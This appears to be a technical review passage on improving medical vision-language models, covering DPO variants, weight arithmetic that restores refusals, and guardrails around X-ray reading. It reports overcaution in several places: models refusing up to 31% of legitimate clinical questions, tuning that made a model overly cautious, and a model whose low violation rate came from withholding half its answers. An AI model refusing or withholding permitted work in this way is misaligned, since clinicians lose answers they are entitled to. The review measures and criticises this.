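An adapter can't correct text dominance in the model's answers about chest X-rays and also leave those answers exactly unchanged. A developer could instead open the gate only when the prompt contains an earlier report, which would confine any change to the cases where text dominance is a risk. Tonmoy and colleagues didn't try this.

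### Restoring refusals lost in medical training

Medical fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, such as falsifying test results. Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *The Forgotten Shield*, found this in Lingshu-7B, a medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They restored the refusals by doing arithmetic on the weights. The method needs three models: the general base model, the medical model made from it, and a copy of the base model with its refusals weakened. Subtracting weights gives one direction for safety and one for medical skill:

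$$v_s = \theta_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad v_m = \theta_{\text{med}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

They remove from $v_s$ the part that lies along $v_m$, so that adding safety doesn't directly undo medical training. Then they rescale both directions and build a new model from the base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + a\,v_s + b\,v_m$$

A search program tries many values of $a$ and $b$ and keeps the pair with the best combined score for safety and medical accuracy. Random values averaged 44% on one medical exam, compared with 75% after the search.

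The table shows results for Lingshu-7B. The safety columns give the share of harmful medical requests that failed, first when sent as plain text and then when placed inside an image.

| Version | Safe, plain text | Safe, request in image | VQA-RAD accuracy | US medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.2% | 34.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Simple safety addition (RESTA) | 100% | 99.8% | 61.4% | 58.5% |
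| One $a$ and $b$ for the whole model | 88.0% | 78.9% | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| Separate $a$ and $b$ for each layer | 98.9% | 99.3% | 58.1% | 64.2% |

Zhao and colleagues recommend separate values for each layer when safety matters most. But this lowered accuracy on VQA-RAD by 9 points, which looks like a poor tradeoff for a hospital that wants the model to read images. Using one pair of values for the whole model was somewhat less safe but kept nearly all the accuracy.

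Zhao and colleagues do not separately report over-refusal, the rate at which the model refuses legitimate questions, such as a doctor asking about a dangerous dose. The safety score does not measure this, since a model that refused every request would score perfectly. The accuracy tests would catch a model that refused everything, but they could miss one that refused only suspicious-sounding questions, because exam questions rarely sound suspicious. LLaVA-Med refused up to 31% of legitimate questions when Xue and colleagues used refusal examples in a prompt.

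### Who can apply these methods

All of these methods need the model's weights, so for a sealed service only the vendor can use them. With an open model, the requirements vary a lot:

| Method | What it needs | Who could realistically do it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency adapter | About 500 pairs of questions with verified answers, and hardware to train a few million weights | A hospital with a machine-learning engineer |
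| Image-swap training (CORAL) | Thousands of well-matched image pairs; the published version used four large data-center processors | A developer or a research hospital |
| MedAlign | Reports or answers for training, and a second medical image model as teacher | A developer or a research hospital |
| Gated adapter | Training data for the new input, and control of the software that routes inputs | A developer or a hospital's software supplier |
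| Restoring refusals | Weights of both the medical model and its base, a copy with weakened refusals, and repeated safety and accuracy tests | The model's developer |

Restoring refusals is also the only one of the five that replaces the original weights throughout the model, so a hospital can't simply switch it off the way it could with an adapter.

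## Preference tuning toward answers grounded in the image

Developers can also train a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. In medical tests, this preference tuning has reduced some severe misreadings of images, but it has often done no better than ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. No medical study appears to have trained a model on conflicts between image and text, or on misleading user claims, and then tested it on kinds of conflict absent from the training.

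### The loss for one pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from an image $x$, a question $q$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The developer keeps a fixed copy of the starting model as a reference, and measures how far training has changed the probability of each answer:

$$r(y \mid x, q) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, q)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability from the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the reference. A positive log-ratio $r$ means that the answer has become more likely. The loss for the pair is

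$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w \mid x, q) - r(y_l \mid x, q)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The strength $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss falls as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. With a small $\beta$, the model can move a long way from the reference before further changes stop paying off.

Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training moves the log-ratios to +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one, the gap is 3 and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55.

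The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so −1 for the preferred answer and −4 for the rejected one also give 0.55, even though the preferred answer is now less likely than before training. Some versions therefore add a term that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer.

### Learning the pairs without the image

In an ordinary preference pair, both answers come with the same image. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* that the model can then tell the answers apart by the question's prior, the answer it would expect before seeing the image. If "no" is the preferred answer in most training questions about effusion, the model can lower the loss by making "no" more likely for every X-ray. The model can also tell the answers apart by style. If GPT-4o wrote all the rejected answers, the model may just learn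 to avoid GPT-4o's phrasing.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, measured this with everyday photographs. While training LLaVA-1.5 on about 5,700 preference pairs, they computed the preferred answers' log-ratio with and without the image, and found that it rose more without the image. Their proposed penalty on the text-only gain reduced hallucinations in general tests. In medicine, the penalty could both help and harm, because some of a model's text-only knowledge is useful. Zhang and colleagues argue that clinical priors reflect the actual prevalence of diseases, and that developers should measure them instead of removing them.

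Preference tuning backfired in an experiment by Hong and Quan (2026), reported in *To See or To Please*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,087 pairs in which the preferred answer was the model's reply to the real photograph and the rejected answer was its reply to a black image. Accuracy changed little, from 72.1% to 71.1%, but the tuned model gave a definite answer 99.7% of the time when shown a black image, up from 45.8%.

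Hong and Quan think that the model memorized the preferred kind of text, but their choice of training pairs may be a simpler explanation. They picked the pairs with an early version of their test, which they later corrected because it had counted many refusals as made-up answers. On their evaluation questions, about two thirds of this model's replies that the early version would have flagged were refusals. If the training pairs were similar, most of the rejected answers were statements like "the image is black", and the training directly taught the model not to make such statements.

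The other attempt trained the model to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning over wrong answers. The model became so cautious about whether objects were present that its accuracy on those questions fell from 85.4% to 46.3%.

### Scoring one answer on two images

The image-contrast version of DPO keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. If $x'$ is an altered copy of the image, the loss is

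$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w \mid x, q) - r(y_w \mid x', q)\,]\big)$$

If the log-ratios of +2 and −1 in the earlier example came entirely from the question's wording, the ordinary loss would still fall to 0.55. In the image-contrast loss, the preferred answer would have a log-ratio of +2 with both images, so the gap would be 0 and the loss would stay at 0.69. The model can lower this loss only by responding to some difference between the images.

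That difference doesn't have to be medical, though. Developers usually make $x'$ by adding noise or cropping, and a model can learn to recognise noise without learning to recognise an effusion. A random crop may also leave the effusion in view, and then the answer is still right for the supposedly worse image.

*MMedPO* (2024) adapts the idea to medicine. It adds noise only to the clinically important region, pairs the noisy image with a hallucinated answer, and gives more weight to pairs that several medical language models and an image tool score as clinically relevant. But the formula in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the right answer on the clean image with the wrong answer on the noisy one. Because the answers differ, the model can again separate them from the text alone.

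### Nine variants on two medical models

Kim and colleagues trained LLaVA-Med 1.5 and HuatuoGPT-Vision with nine forms of DPO, using 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data. They also fine-tuned each model on the correct answers alone, a comparison that many papers on preference tuning lack. The accuracy figures are averages over three question sets, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. Report completeness measures how much of a radiologist's chest X-ray report appears in the model's report.

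| Training | What it compares | LLaVA-Med accuracy | HuatuoGPT accuracy | LLaVA-Med report completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 38.7% | 49.1% | 15.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nothing; correct answers only | 41.0% | 51.9% | 11.0 |
| Text-Hallu | Correct answer and GPT-4o's false version | 41.3% | 53.2% | 11.0 |
| Text-Hallu + NLL | Same, with a direct reward for the correct answer | 42.0% | 51.7% | 13.1 |
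| Text-Noise | Correct answer and the model's reply to a noisy image | 39.0% | 51.1% | 17.7 |
| Text-Noise + NLL | Same, with the direct reward | 40.6% | 52.4% | 13.1 |
| IRPO | The best and worst of the model's own 20 replies | 39.0% | 52.7% | 18.3 |
| Image-Noise | Clean image and noisy image | 40.0% | 49.6% | 12.2 |
| Image-ROI | Clean image and one with noise on the key region | 41.0% | 52.4% | 11.3 |
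| mDPO | Correct answer and reply to a crop; full image and crop | 41.9% | 50.9% | 12.8 |
| MMedPO | Correct answer on clean image, false one on noisy image | 40.1% | 51.8% | 10.8 |

Every variant was more accurate than the original model, but only Text-Hallu beat supervised fine-tuning on both models, by 0.3 and 1.3 points. Contrasting images gave no general advantage, and Image-Noise did worse than supervised fine-tuning on both models.

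Seven of the nine variants made LLaVA-Med's reports less complete, while HuatuoGPT's reports hardly changed. On captions for 164 teaching images, Image-Noise cut LLaVA-Med's score for contradicting the reference from 19.6 to 9.4. Completeness also fell slightly, from 9.1 to 8.2, and the captions still left out most of what the reference contained.

A physician and a medical student, neither of them a radiologist, then compared LLaVA-Med's outputs with the reference text on 40 captions and 40 reports. The table gives the share of outputs with each kind of misreading.

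| Training | Captions, severe | Captions, minor | Reports, severe | Reports, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 15.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| Text-Hallu | 50.0% | 30.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 60.0% | 35.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that DPO mostly turns severe errors into minor ones. This is a fair summary, since only 20% of Text-Hallu's captions and 5% of its reports were free of misreadings. Making errors less severe still has some value for a hospital, and the review shows a larger benefit from DPO than the accuracy scores do. Text-Hallu and supervised fine-tuning had nearly the same accuracy on questions, but Text-Hallu made severe errors in 20 of 40 captions, compared with 34 for supervised fine-tuning.

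DPO was also more prone to overtraining than supervised fine-tuning. When Kim and colleagues trained LLaVA-Med for four passes through the data instead of three, all nine DPO variants lost between 3 and 8 points of accuracy, while the supervised fine-tuning version lost none. HuatuoGPT was stable under both methods, so the problem depends on the model.

### Pairs built from the model's own mistakes

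Four errors recurred in the reviewers' notes: naming the wrong type of scan, confusing left and right, naming the wrong body part, and being too vague about location. Kim and colleagues built 10,000 new pairs around these errors. GPT-4o changed one detail in a correct answer, such as "right" to "left", and kept the rest. For the image contrast, they retrieved another real image that differed in the same detail.

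LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose to 45.6%, the benchmark's most encouraging result, 3.6 points above the best earlier variant and 4.6 above supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy was nearly the same after training on the text pairs alone (45.5%), the image pairs alone (45.6%) or both (45.4%), so the result doesn't show that image contrast helps. The gain seems to come from choosing relevant errors.

The gain may also come partly from better guesses. Kim and colleagues didn't repeat the questions with the image removed, so they can't say how much of the 45.6% depends on the image. They tested the new pairs only on question answering and only with LLaVA-Med.

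### Two real slides with opposite findings

Zhang and colleagues distinguished answers based on the image from guesses. They studied pathology, where the images are digitised microscope slides of tissue. In a first test on 129 lymph-node slides, most of the 17 models gave the same answers whether they received the slide, the marked tumor or a blank image.

Their benchmark, CleanSlide, has 148,654 multiple-choice questions about 9,985 slides. It separates three possible sources of a correct answer:

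- Contamination means that the model has met the patient, the hospital or the question in training. CleanSlide's training and test sets share no patients, hospitals or repeated questions. This protects models trained on CleanSlide, but models released earlier may already have seen some of its cases.
- The prior is what the model can work out from the question. Zhang and colleagues measure it by asking the same question with a blank image.
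- Evidence is what the slide adds. They measure it by the gain over the blank image, mainly on 13,717 test questions that general models had failed to answer from the text.

Their training method, Pair-DPO, uses two real slides from different patients with the same type of cancer, treated at the same hospital. The question is identical, for example whether the tumor contains necrosis (dead tissue), but the pathology reports give opposite answers. If $y_A$ is correct for slide $x_A$ and $y_B$ for slide $x_B$, the loss is

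$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(\beta[r(y_A \mid x_A) - r(y_A \mid x_B)]\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(\beta[r(y_B \mid x_B) - r(y_B \mid x_A)]\big)$$

Each half compares the same answer across two slides, so any effect of the question, the cancer type or the hospital's staining style on the model's answer cancels out. The slides also contain no artificial noise for the model to detect. The model could still rely on a related feature, such as a more aggressive-looking tumor, instead of the necrosis itself.

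PairSlide, the model they trained this way, scored 67.4% on those 13,717 questions with the slide and 57.8% without it. The slide therefore added 9.6 points. The paper's headline figure of 15.29% is a composite called evidence-weighted accuracy:

$$\text{EWA} = \text{Acc}_{\text{image}} \times \max\left(0, \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}}\right)$$

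For PairSlide this is $0.674 \times 0.096/0.422$, or about 0.153. No previously published model scored above 4.32 on the same scale (as a percentage).

Most of PairSlide's 15.29 didn't come from the new loss. Zhang and colleagues trained comparison models from the same starting point for the same number of steps:

| Training | EWA | Right answer goes with right slide | Sensitivity to the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
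| Ordinary training on correct answers | 12.55 | 60.5% | 0.084 |
| With mDPO pairs (altered slides) | 13.94 | 60.7% | 0.090 |
| With Pair-DPO pairs (real slides) | 15.29 | 65.5% | 0.108 |

The pair loss raised EWA by 2.7 points, but the confidence intervals overlap. The middle column covers cases where the model gave different answers for the two slides, one of them $y_A$. Random guessing would give 50%.

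Sensitivity improved most clearly, but it is still very low. It is the sum of the absolute changes in the answer options' probabilities when one slide replaces the other. A score of 0.108 means that only about 5 percentage points of probability moved between options, even though the correct answer had reversed. Even a perfect model wouldn't reverse every answer, because a report describes the whole specimen and a slide shows only one section. But the question and the model's prior still largely determine its answers.

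The results held up reasonably well on other data. The slide added 9.6 points on one outside collection and 15.3 on another, though the second had only 240 questions. On everyday photographs, Pair-DPO raised sensitivity by 6% to 25% over ordinary training for most of the eight general models tested, with much smaller gains in accuracy.

This method should suit chest X-rays, since large collections already include reports that record the same findings as present or absent. It would also avoid a flaw in CORAL, the adapter trained on swapped images, where a pair could combine questions about different findings.

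### Reversing the preference when the image changes

Reports are harder to pair than short answers, because two reports differ in wording as well as in facts. The usual method marks the radiologist's report as preferred over the model's, so the model may learn to copy the radiologist's style. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo et al., 2026) describes DPO-Clin, a method meant to remove the difference in style. It lists the findings that the model invented, missed or wrongly called present or absent. GPT-4o then corrects those findings in the model's report and keeps the model's wording.

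The method next looks for a real image that fits the uncorrected report. With the original image $x_1$, the corrected report $y_1$ is preferred to the uncorrected one, $y_2$. With the retrieved image $x_2$, the preference reverses. If $g(x) = r(y_1 \mid x) - r(y_2 \mid x)$ is the gap in favor of the corrected report when the model sees image $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g(x_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta\,g(x_2)\big)$$

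A preference based only on the text increases this loss. If the model favors $y_1$ by the same gap of 3 whichever image it is given, the two terms are 0.55 and 0.85, which add up to 1.41, compared with 1.39 before training.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to two report-writing models. On MIMIC-CXR, the F1 score for 14 chest conditions rose from 0.504 to 0.545 for one model and from 0.627 to 0.654 for the other, compared with 0.530 and 0.639 for MMedPO. Both models also improved on a second X-ray collection they hadn't trained on. For the first model, ordinary DPO with the corrected reports produced about two thirds of the gain on a related score that weights all 14 conditions equally, and reversing the preference added the rest.

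When GPT-4o corrected reports without the list of errors, training on its corrections left the second model slightly worse than before, at 0.615.

DPO-Clin also trains the model to be more confident about correct findings it is unsure of. Hu and colleagues show that uncertainty fell for correct findings, but not how it changed for wrong ones. If the model became more confident about those too, a system that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would miss more errors. All the reported scores are automatic, so it isn't known whether radiologists would prefer the new reports.

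### When doctors prefer the lower-scoring model

Automatic scores can be misleading. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter text-only model on more than 8,000 patient records. They compared supervised fine-tuning with further training by DPO and by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a case and favors those scoring above the group's average.

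GRPO had the best automatic scores, averaging 77.1% accuracy against 76.7% for supervised fine-tuning. Doctors also reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each plan. They chose the supervised model's plan as the best 51.2% of the time, the GRPO model's 26.2% and the treating physician's original plan 22.7%. They rated the supervised model's reasoning and feasibility slightly higher, but the GRPO model hallucinated slightly less often (15.0% against 18.6%).

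The reward may explain the difference. It covered the type of infertility, the treatment, the stimulation protocol and the hormone dose, but not the explanation that doctors would read, so GRPO training did not encourage clear explanations.

The doctors didn't review the DPO model, so the study doesn't directly show whether clinicians like preference-tuned answers. DPO did poorly on one automatic measure, the share of initial diagnoses that at least partly matched the record, which fell from 87.5% to 41.3%. Liu and colleagues suspect that noisy or ambiguous training examples caused the drop. In every training pair, they labeled the patient's record as the better answer and the supervised model's output as the worse one, even in 300 examples where the model had chosen the right treatment and protocol. The supervised model's diagnoses usually matched the record at least partly, so DPO was often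 training the model against acceptable diagnoses.

### Who supplies the preferences

In these medical studies, the better answer in a preference pair usually comes from an existing report or dataset, and software or another model supplies the worse one. Clinicians seldom choose between the two. This makes it practical to build 10,000 pairs, but the source's errors carry over into them. When pathologists reviewed a sample of the questions that CleanSlide had taken from older benchmarks, they judged the marked answer correct in an estimated 86% of cases.

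The evidence is mixed on whether an outside model should write the answers. *HSCR* (2025) reports that medical models would rarely produce the answers in GPT-4o's pairs themselves, and argues that this makes the pairs poor training material. In the nine-variant benchmark, however, both models were more accurate with Text-Hallu, which used false answers written by GPT-4o, than with Text-Noise, which used the model's own mistakes.

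Most of this training can be done with an adapter, which saves memory because switching it off restores the reference model that DPO needs. Hu and colleagues used LoRA on four consumer graphics cards. Zhang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter together with the parts that feed slides into the language model. Training these 59.3 million weights took 44.5 hours on two data-center processors. Chen and Li instead retrained all the weights of their 7-billion-weight model.

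### Training on conflict without losing correct text

None of these medical studies included a false report or a mistaken user in the training pairs. The closest experiment comes from outside medicine. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) used general-knowledge passages, presented either as text or as a picture of the text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO to prefer the true answer over one from a misleading picture, then tested it on a different dataset, where a passage and a picture supported two different false answers.

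Among answers that followed one of the two sources, DPO raised the share matching the text from 84% to 94% when the image came first. The share matching the image when the text came first barely changed, from 84% to 83%. Supervised fine-tuning on conflicting examples did better, reducing the imbalance between the two sources in both orders, but the imbalance remained large.

The DPO pairs only showed the picture to be wrong, so nothing in them trained the model to recognize when a picture is reliable. A medical developer who trained only on false reports would risk the opposite mistake, a model that ignores reports altogether. An even mix of true and false reports would also be a problem, because in a yes/no task a report that is right half the time carries no information, and a model trained for accuracy would learn to disregard it. But if a hospital's reports are right 95% of the time,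 each one gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of its answer.

Pair-DPO suggests a way to avoid this problem, though nobody appears to have tried it. A developer could pair the same earlier report with two X-rays that have opposite findings, making the report true of one and false of the other. The report's influence would cancel out of the pair loss, which would then train the model to use the image without training it to discount the report. Any ordinary accuracy training used alongside the pair loss would still need true and false reports in realistic proportions.

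A model trained this way might still give in to an insistent user, because the training pairs would contain no user pressure. Developers would have to test for this separately, both with users who are right and with users who are wrong.

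## Checks placed around the model

A hospital that can't retrain its model can still check the model's inputs and outputs. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, leaves out accuracy on the grounds that it is arguably a requirement for the model rather than the guardrail. But a misread X-ray is entirely a problem of accuracy, so a medical guardrail has to do more than most existing ones do.

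An example shows what each check can do. A patient has a small new pleural effusion. The hospital's software attaches last month's report, which says there is no effusion, to today's X-ray. A doctor asks the model, "Is there pleural effusion?" If the evidence is as strong as in the earlier example of a faint shadow (−4 from the report and +1 from the X-ray), the yes/no margin is −3, and the model has about a 95% chance of wrongly answering no.

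### Guard models for harmful content

Many guardrails are moderation models, which look for harmful content and do not check diagnoses. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduced a family of vision-language models that give an image a safety rating, a category and a reason. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, tested LlavaGuard on 11 policies, including hate, violence, self-harm and spam.

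*ThinkingGuard* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because its guard, trained from Qwen3-VL-8B, checks the image and text together for danger. In one example, a user asks how to get rid of flying insects, and the photograph shows an alcohol-based insecticide near an open flame. On MSSBench, where the same request can be safe or unsafe depending on the image, the guard caught 57% of the unsafe cases. Its accuracy of 71.8% implies that it also flagged about 13% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an older guard from Meta, caught none of the unsafe cases.

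Both kinds of guard would let the effusion request through, correctly by their own standards, because the user isn't asking for anything harmful. Misinformation is one of ThinkingGuard's nine categories, but the guard would have to read the X-ray to recognise that last month's report is wrong. Its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is not promising for this task, since it abandoned 54% of its correct answers in the forged-prescription study. A high moderation score is therefore weak evidence that a guard can catch a wrong reading.

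Moderation can also block legitimate work. A clinical photograph of a wound or genital skin may look like banned content, so a hospital would have to measure how often moderation wrongly blocks its own images.

### Screening the input

The simplest input check compares patient identifiers. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) includes one in a set of rules for text-only clinical models. If the identifier in a model's request to the record system differs from the current patient's, the software blocks the answer and doesn't let the model try again. With Llama 3.1 8B, the software blocked 34.5% of 200 scenarios, all because of mismatched identifiers, since no other rule led to an outright block in that setup.

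An exact match on record numbers can't detect another patient's findings filed under the right number. It would also wrongly block a patient who has two record numbers.

Software should also check that the image is the right kind. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced chest X-rays with a photograph of a cat and asked whether various findings were present. Gemma-4-26B usually declined to answer. Every answer that it, Qwen3-VL-32B or MedGemma 1.5 did give was "no", which a doctor would read as a normal result.

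A model could in principle notice when an image and its accompanying text have matching identifiers but mismatched contents. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) tested this by pairing clinical text with the wrong medical image. Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of the mismatches, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0%. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The skill also seems trainable. In *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of contradictions between everyday images and text, fine-tuning improved some models' accuracy by over 75%. Every sample in it contains a contradiction, though, so the scores don't show how often a trained model would wrongly flag a matching pair.

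Filtering the patient's history is easier, since software can sort reports by body part. It would mainly help smaller models. In the old-reports experiment, Restrepo and colleagues report negative flip rates of up to 18.8% for MedGemma 1.5 but no more than 2.8% for GPT-5. A body-part filter would still have let through that experiment's old chest report, which was probably the most misleading one. It could also remove a useful report, such as an abdominal CT that mentions fluid at the base of the lungs.

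Sentences that assert a diagnosis are the hardest to screen because many of them are true. If a filter had deleted them all, FundusExpert would have lost the 10 points of accuracy it gained from true sentences.

Last month's report in the example passes all of these checks because it belongs to the right patient and describes the right body part. A rule against old reports would catch it, but would also remove the earlier reports that a radiologist compares against to decide whether a finding is new.

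### Asking again without the text

The software can send the model the same question twice, once with all the material and once with only the image, and flag the case if the answers differ. This way, it doesn't have to decide in advance which text to trust. The check requires one extra call and works even when the model's internals are inaccessible.

Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *ModaLens*, provide the best evidence that the second call adds information. They asked MedGemma-27B 14 yes/no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with another, usually from the same patient. The swap changed 4.26% of answers when the radiology report was in the prompt and 20.94% when it wasn't. Three other models showed the same pattern. Telling MedGemma that the report might be wrong made no clear difference, so adding a warning does not replace removing the report.

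A model can respond to an image and still misread it. In 800 trials, the replacement X-ray had a different correct answer from the original, according to manual labels. The model's answer matched the new X-ray in 37.8% of these trials with the report and 51.9% without it, which is still close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Findings also varied widely around the average. Without the report, MedGemma answered yes on at least 97.8% of X-rays for five of the 14 questions, including the one about atelectasis. For those questions, the comparison would flag almost every case where the full answer was no, whatever the X-ray showed. Swapping the X-ray had the largest effect on pleural effusion, moving its margin by an average of 0.86 with the report and 3.96 without it.

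The swap-test scores allow a rough estimate of what the comparison would catch. GPT-5 was right on 67% of cases from the X-ray alone, 83% with the patient's own text and 18% with another patient's text. If the errors in the two calls are independent, 100 cases divide as follows:

| Outcome | Patient's own text | Another patient's text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, flagged | 11 | 55 |
| Wrong answer, passed | 6 | 27 |
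| Right answer, flagged | 27 | 6 |
| Right answer, passed | 56 | 12 |

The check catches two thirds of the errors in both columns, but it flags nearly 40% of ordinary cases, and about 70% of those flags fall on correct answers. Sending a random 40% of cases to a doctor would catch only 40% of the errors, so the comparison is better than random selection, though it requires a lot of rereading. If one case in 100 had another patient's text, fewer than 2% of the flags would fall on such cases. The independence assumption probably makes these results look too good, because some X-rays will be hard in both calls.

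The comparison would be useless for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, which scored 50% from the X-ray alone, because it would catch half the errors by flagging half of all cases.

*CheXFuse* (2026) provides a measured example of false alarms, although it studies a trained X-ray classifier rather than a vision-language model. The image-only and text-only versions persistently disagreed on 38 test cases, and the version that used both sources was right on 37 of them. A check that flagged differences between the image-only and combined answers would have raised 37 false alarms and caught one real error.

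A separate image model may give a better second opinion than rerunning the vision-language model without its text. Lotfinia and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from the image encoder RAD-DINO. It identified whether a finding was present with a balanced accuracy of 68.5%, higher than any vision-language model they tested. The classifier receives no text, so what a report or user says cannot affect its output.

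*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes earlier systems that use disease classifiers to audit generated reports. It also describes ChatCAD, an earlier system that gives a language model the classifier's output as text. When text dominance is the concern, comparing the classifier's output with the model's answer outside the model seems safer, because a finding placed in the prompt is just another sentence for the model to weigh against the report.

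In the example, removing the report leaves a margin of +1, so the model answers yes. The two answers disagree, so the software flags the case. If the model had missed the small effusion, both answers would have been no and the software would not have flagged the error.

### Rules on the output

Software can also hold an answer to fixed rules before anyone sees it. In the system that Wu and colleagues tested, the model fills in a "safety card" with each answer. The card states what kind of action the answer recommends, how confident the model is, what information is missing and which patient's records it used. Fifteen rules, grouped into five gates, then check the answer and the card:

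- The schema gate checks that the card has the right format.
- The authority gate stops the model from giving patients a diagnosis or treatment recommendation directly.
- The completeness gate requires a question or a referral when confidence is low or the inputs contradict each other.
- The tool gate checks patient identifiers and requires evidence for high-impact advice.
- The metamorphic gate compares answers to altered versions of a scenario, for example to check that removing information doesn't make the advice more specific.

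If an answer breaks a rule, the software usually sends it back to the model with instructions for fixing it. After two failed attempts, the software refers the case to a clinician.

The wrong "no" about the effusion could pass all five gates. It is in the right format, refers to the right patient, and goes to a doctor. The rule on contradictory inputs helps only if something has already detected the contradiction. The confidence on the card is the model's own estimate. The rule on evidence could even make the error look supported, since last month's report would presumably count as a source.

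Rules can also reject good answers. One rule accepts advice to seek care only if it contains one of 14 listed phrases, so it would reject a clear warning that was worded differently.

A second language model can review the text for errors that fixed rules miss. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 came close to radiologists at finding 150 errors that researchers had inserted into 100 of 200 reports. But a model given only the text can't detect when a well-written report contradicts the X-ray.

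Restricting a model to a fixed list of answers has a similar limit, because it guarantees that the choice is valid but not that it is correct. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, made text-only models choose among four options for suspected stroke, after a case summary and a short series of guideline steps. The share of cases with a hallucination fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. These reductions came from the whole framework, so the effect of the four options alone is unknown.

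### The same rules on five models

Wu and colleagues applied their rules to five models, using 200 synthetic scenarios and 200 drawn from hospital records. They scored each system with and without handoff. With handoff, a message telling the user to consult a healthcare provider replaced any blocked or escalated answer. Without it, they scored the model's original answer.

The table shows the share of answers that violated a safety rule in the synthetic scenarios. The columns with rules use the version with repair and extra prompts to help the model produce a valid card.

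| Base model | No rules | Rules, with handoff | Rules, without handoff | Answers delivered with handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

Without handoff, the five systems' residual risk ranged from 0.5% to 49.5% under identical rules. With handoff, they appear about equally safe, but Qwen reached 2.5% by withholding nearly half its answers, and a system that withheld every answer would score close to zero. A guardrail's score therefore depends on the rules, the model and the staffing together, and a hospital can't assume the same score for another model.

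Much of the difference comes from whether a model can repair its answers. Qwen often produced malformed cards, and fewer than 10% of its repairs succeeded. Claude, Gemma and Llama succeeded in 75% to 96% of their repair attempts. Llama still did badly overall because the identifier check allows no repair.

Even fine-tuning the same model can change the result. When Wu and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on safety examples, the model's violation rate without the rules rose by 13 to 38 points, mainly because it stopped producing valid cards. The rules with handoff limited the harm, and adding 400 formatting examples to the training data fixed the problem. A hospital that adds an adapter to make its model more consistent would need to retest the guardrail.

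The larger Llama 3.1 70B did much better. On 2,935 scenarios based on records from three hospitals, violations fell from 24.9% without rules to 2.4% with rules alone and 0.0% with rules and handoff.

An emergency physician then reviewed 50 final outputs from the 70B system with handoff, without knowing which ones the rules had stopped. Of the 30 answers that the rules had allowed, the physician rated 5 as potentially harmful, including 2 as potentially catastrophic. All five were errors of clinical reasoning, such as misinterpreted laboratory results or a missed neurological emergency. With so few cases, the true share of potentially harmful answers could be from 7% to 34%. The 0.0% means only that the answers followed the rules. Misreading an X-ray because of an old report would be the same kind of error, but this study included no images.

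### Referral when the model seems unsure

Referral makes sense because radiologists still read X-rays better than these models. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. How much referral helps depends on whether the software picks the right cases and whether clinicians then notice an error after seeing the model's answer.

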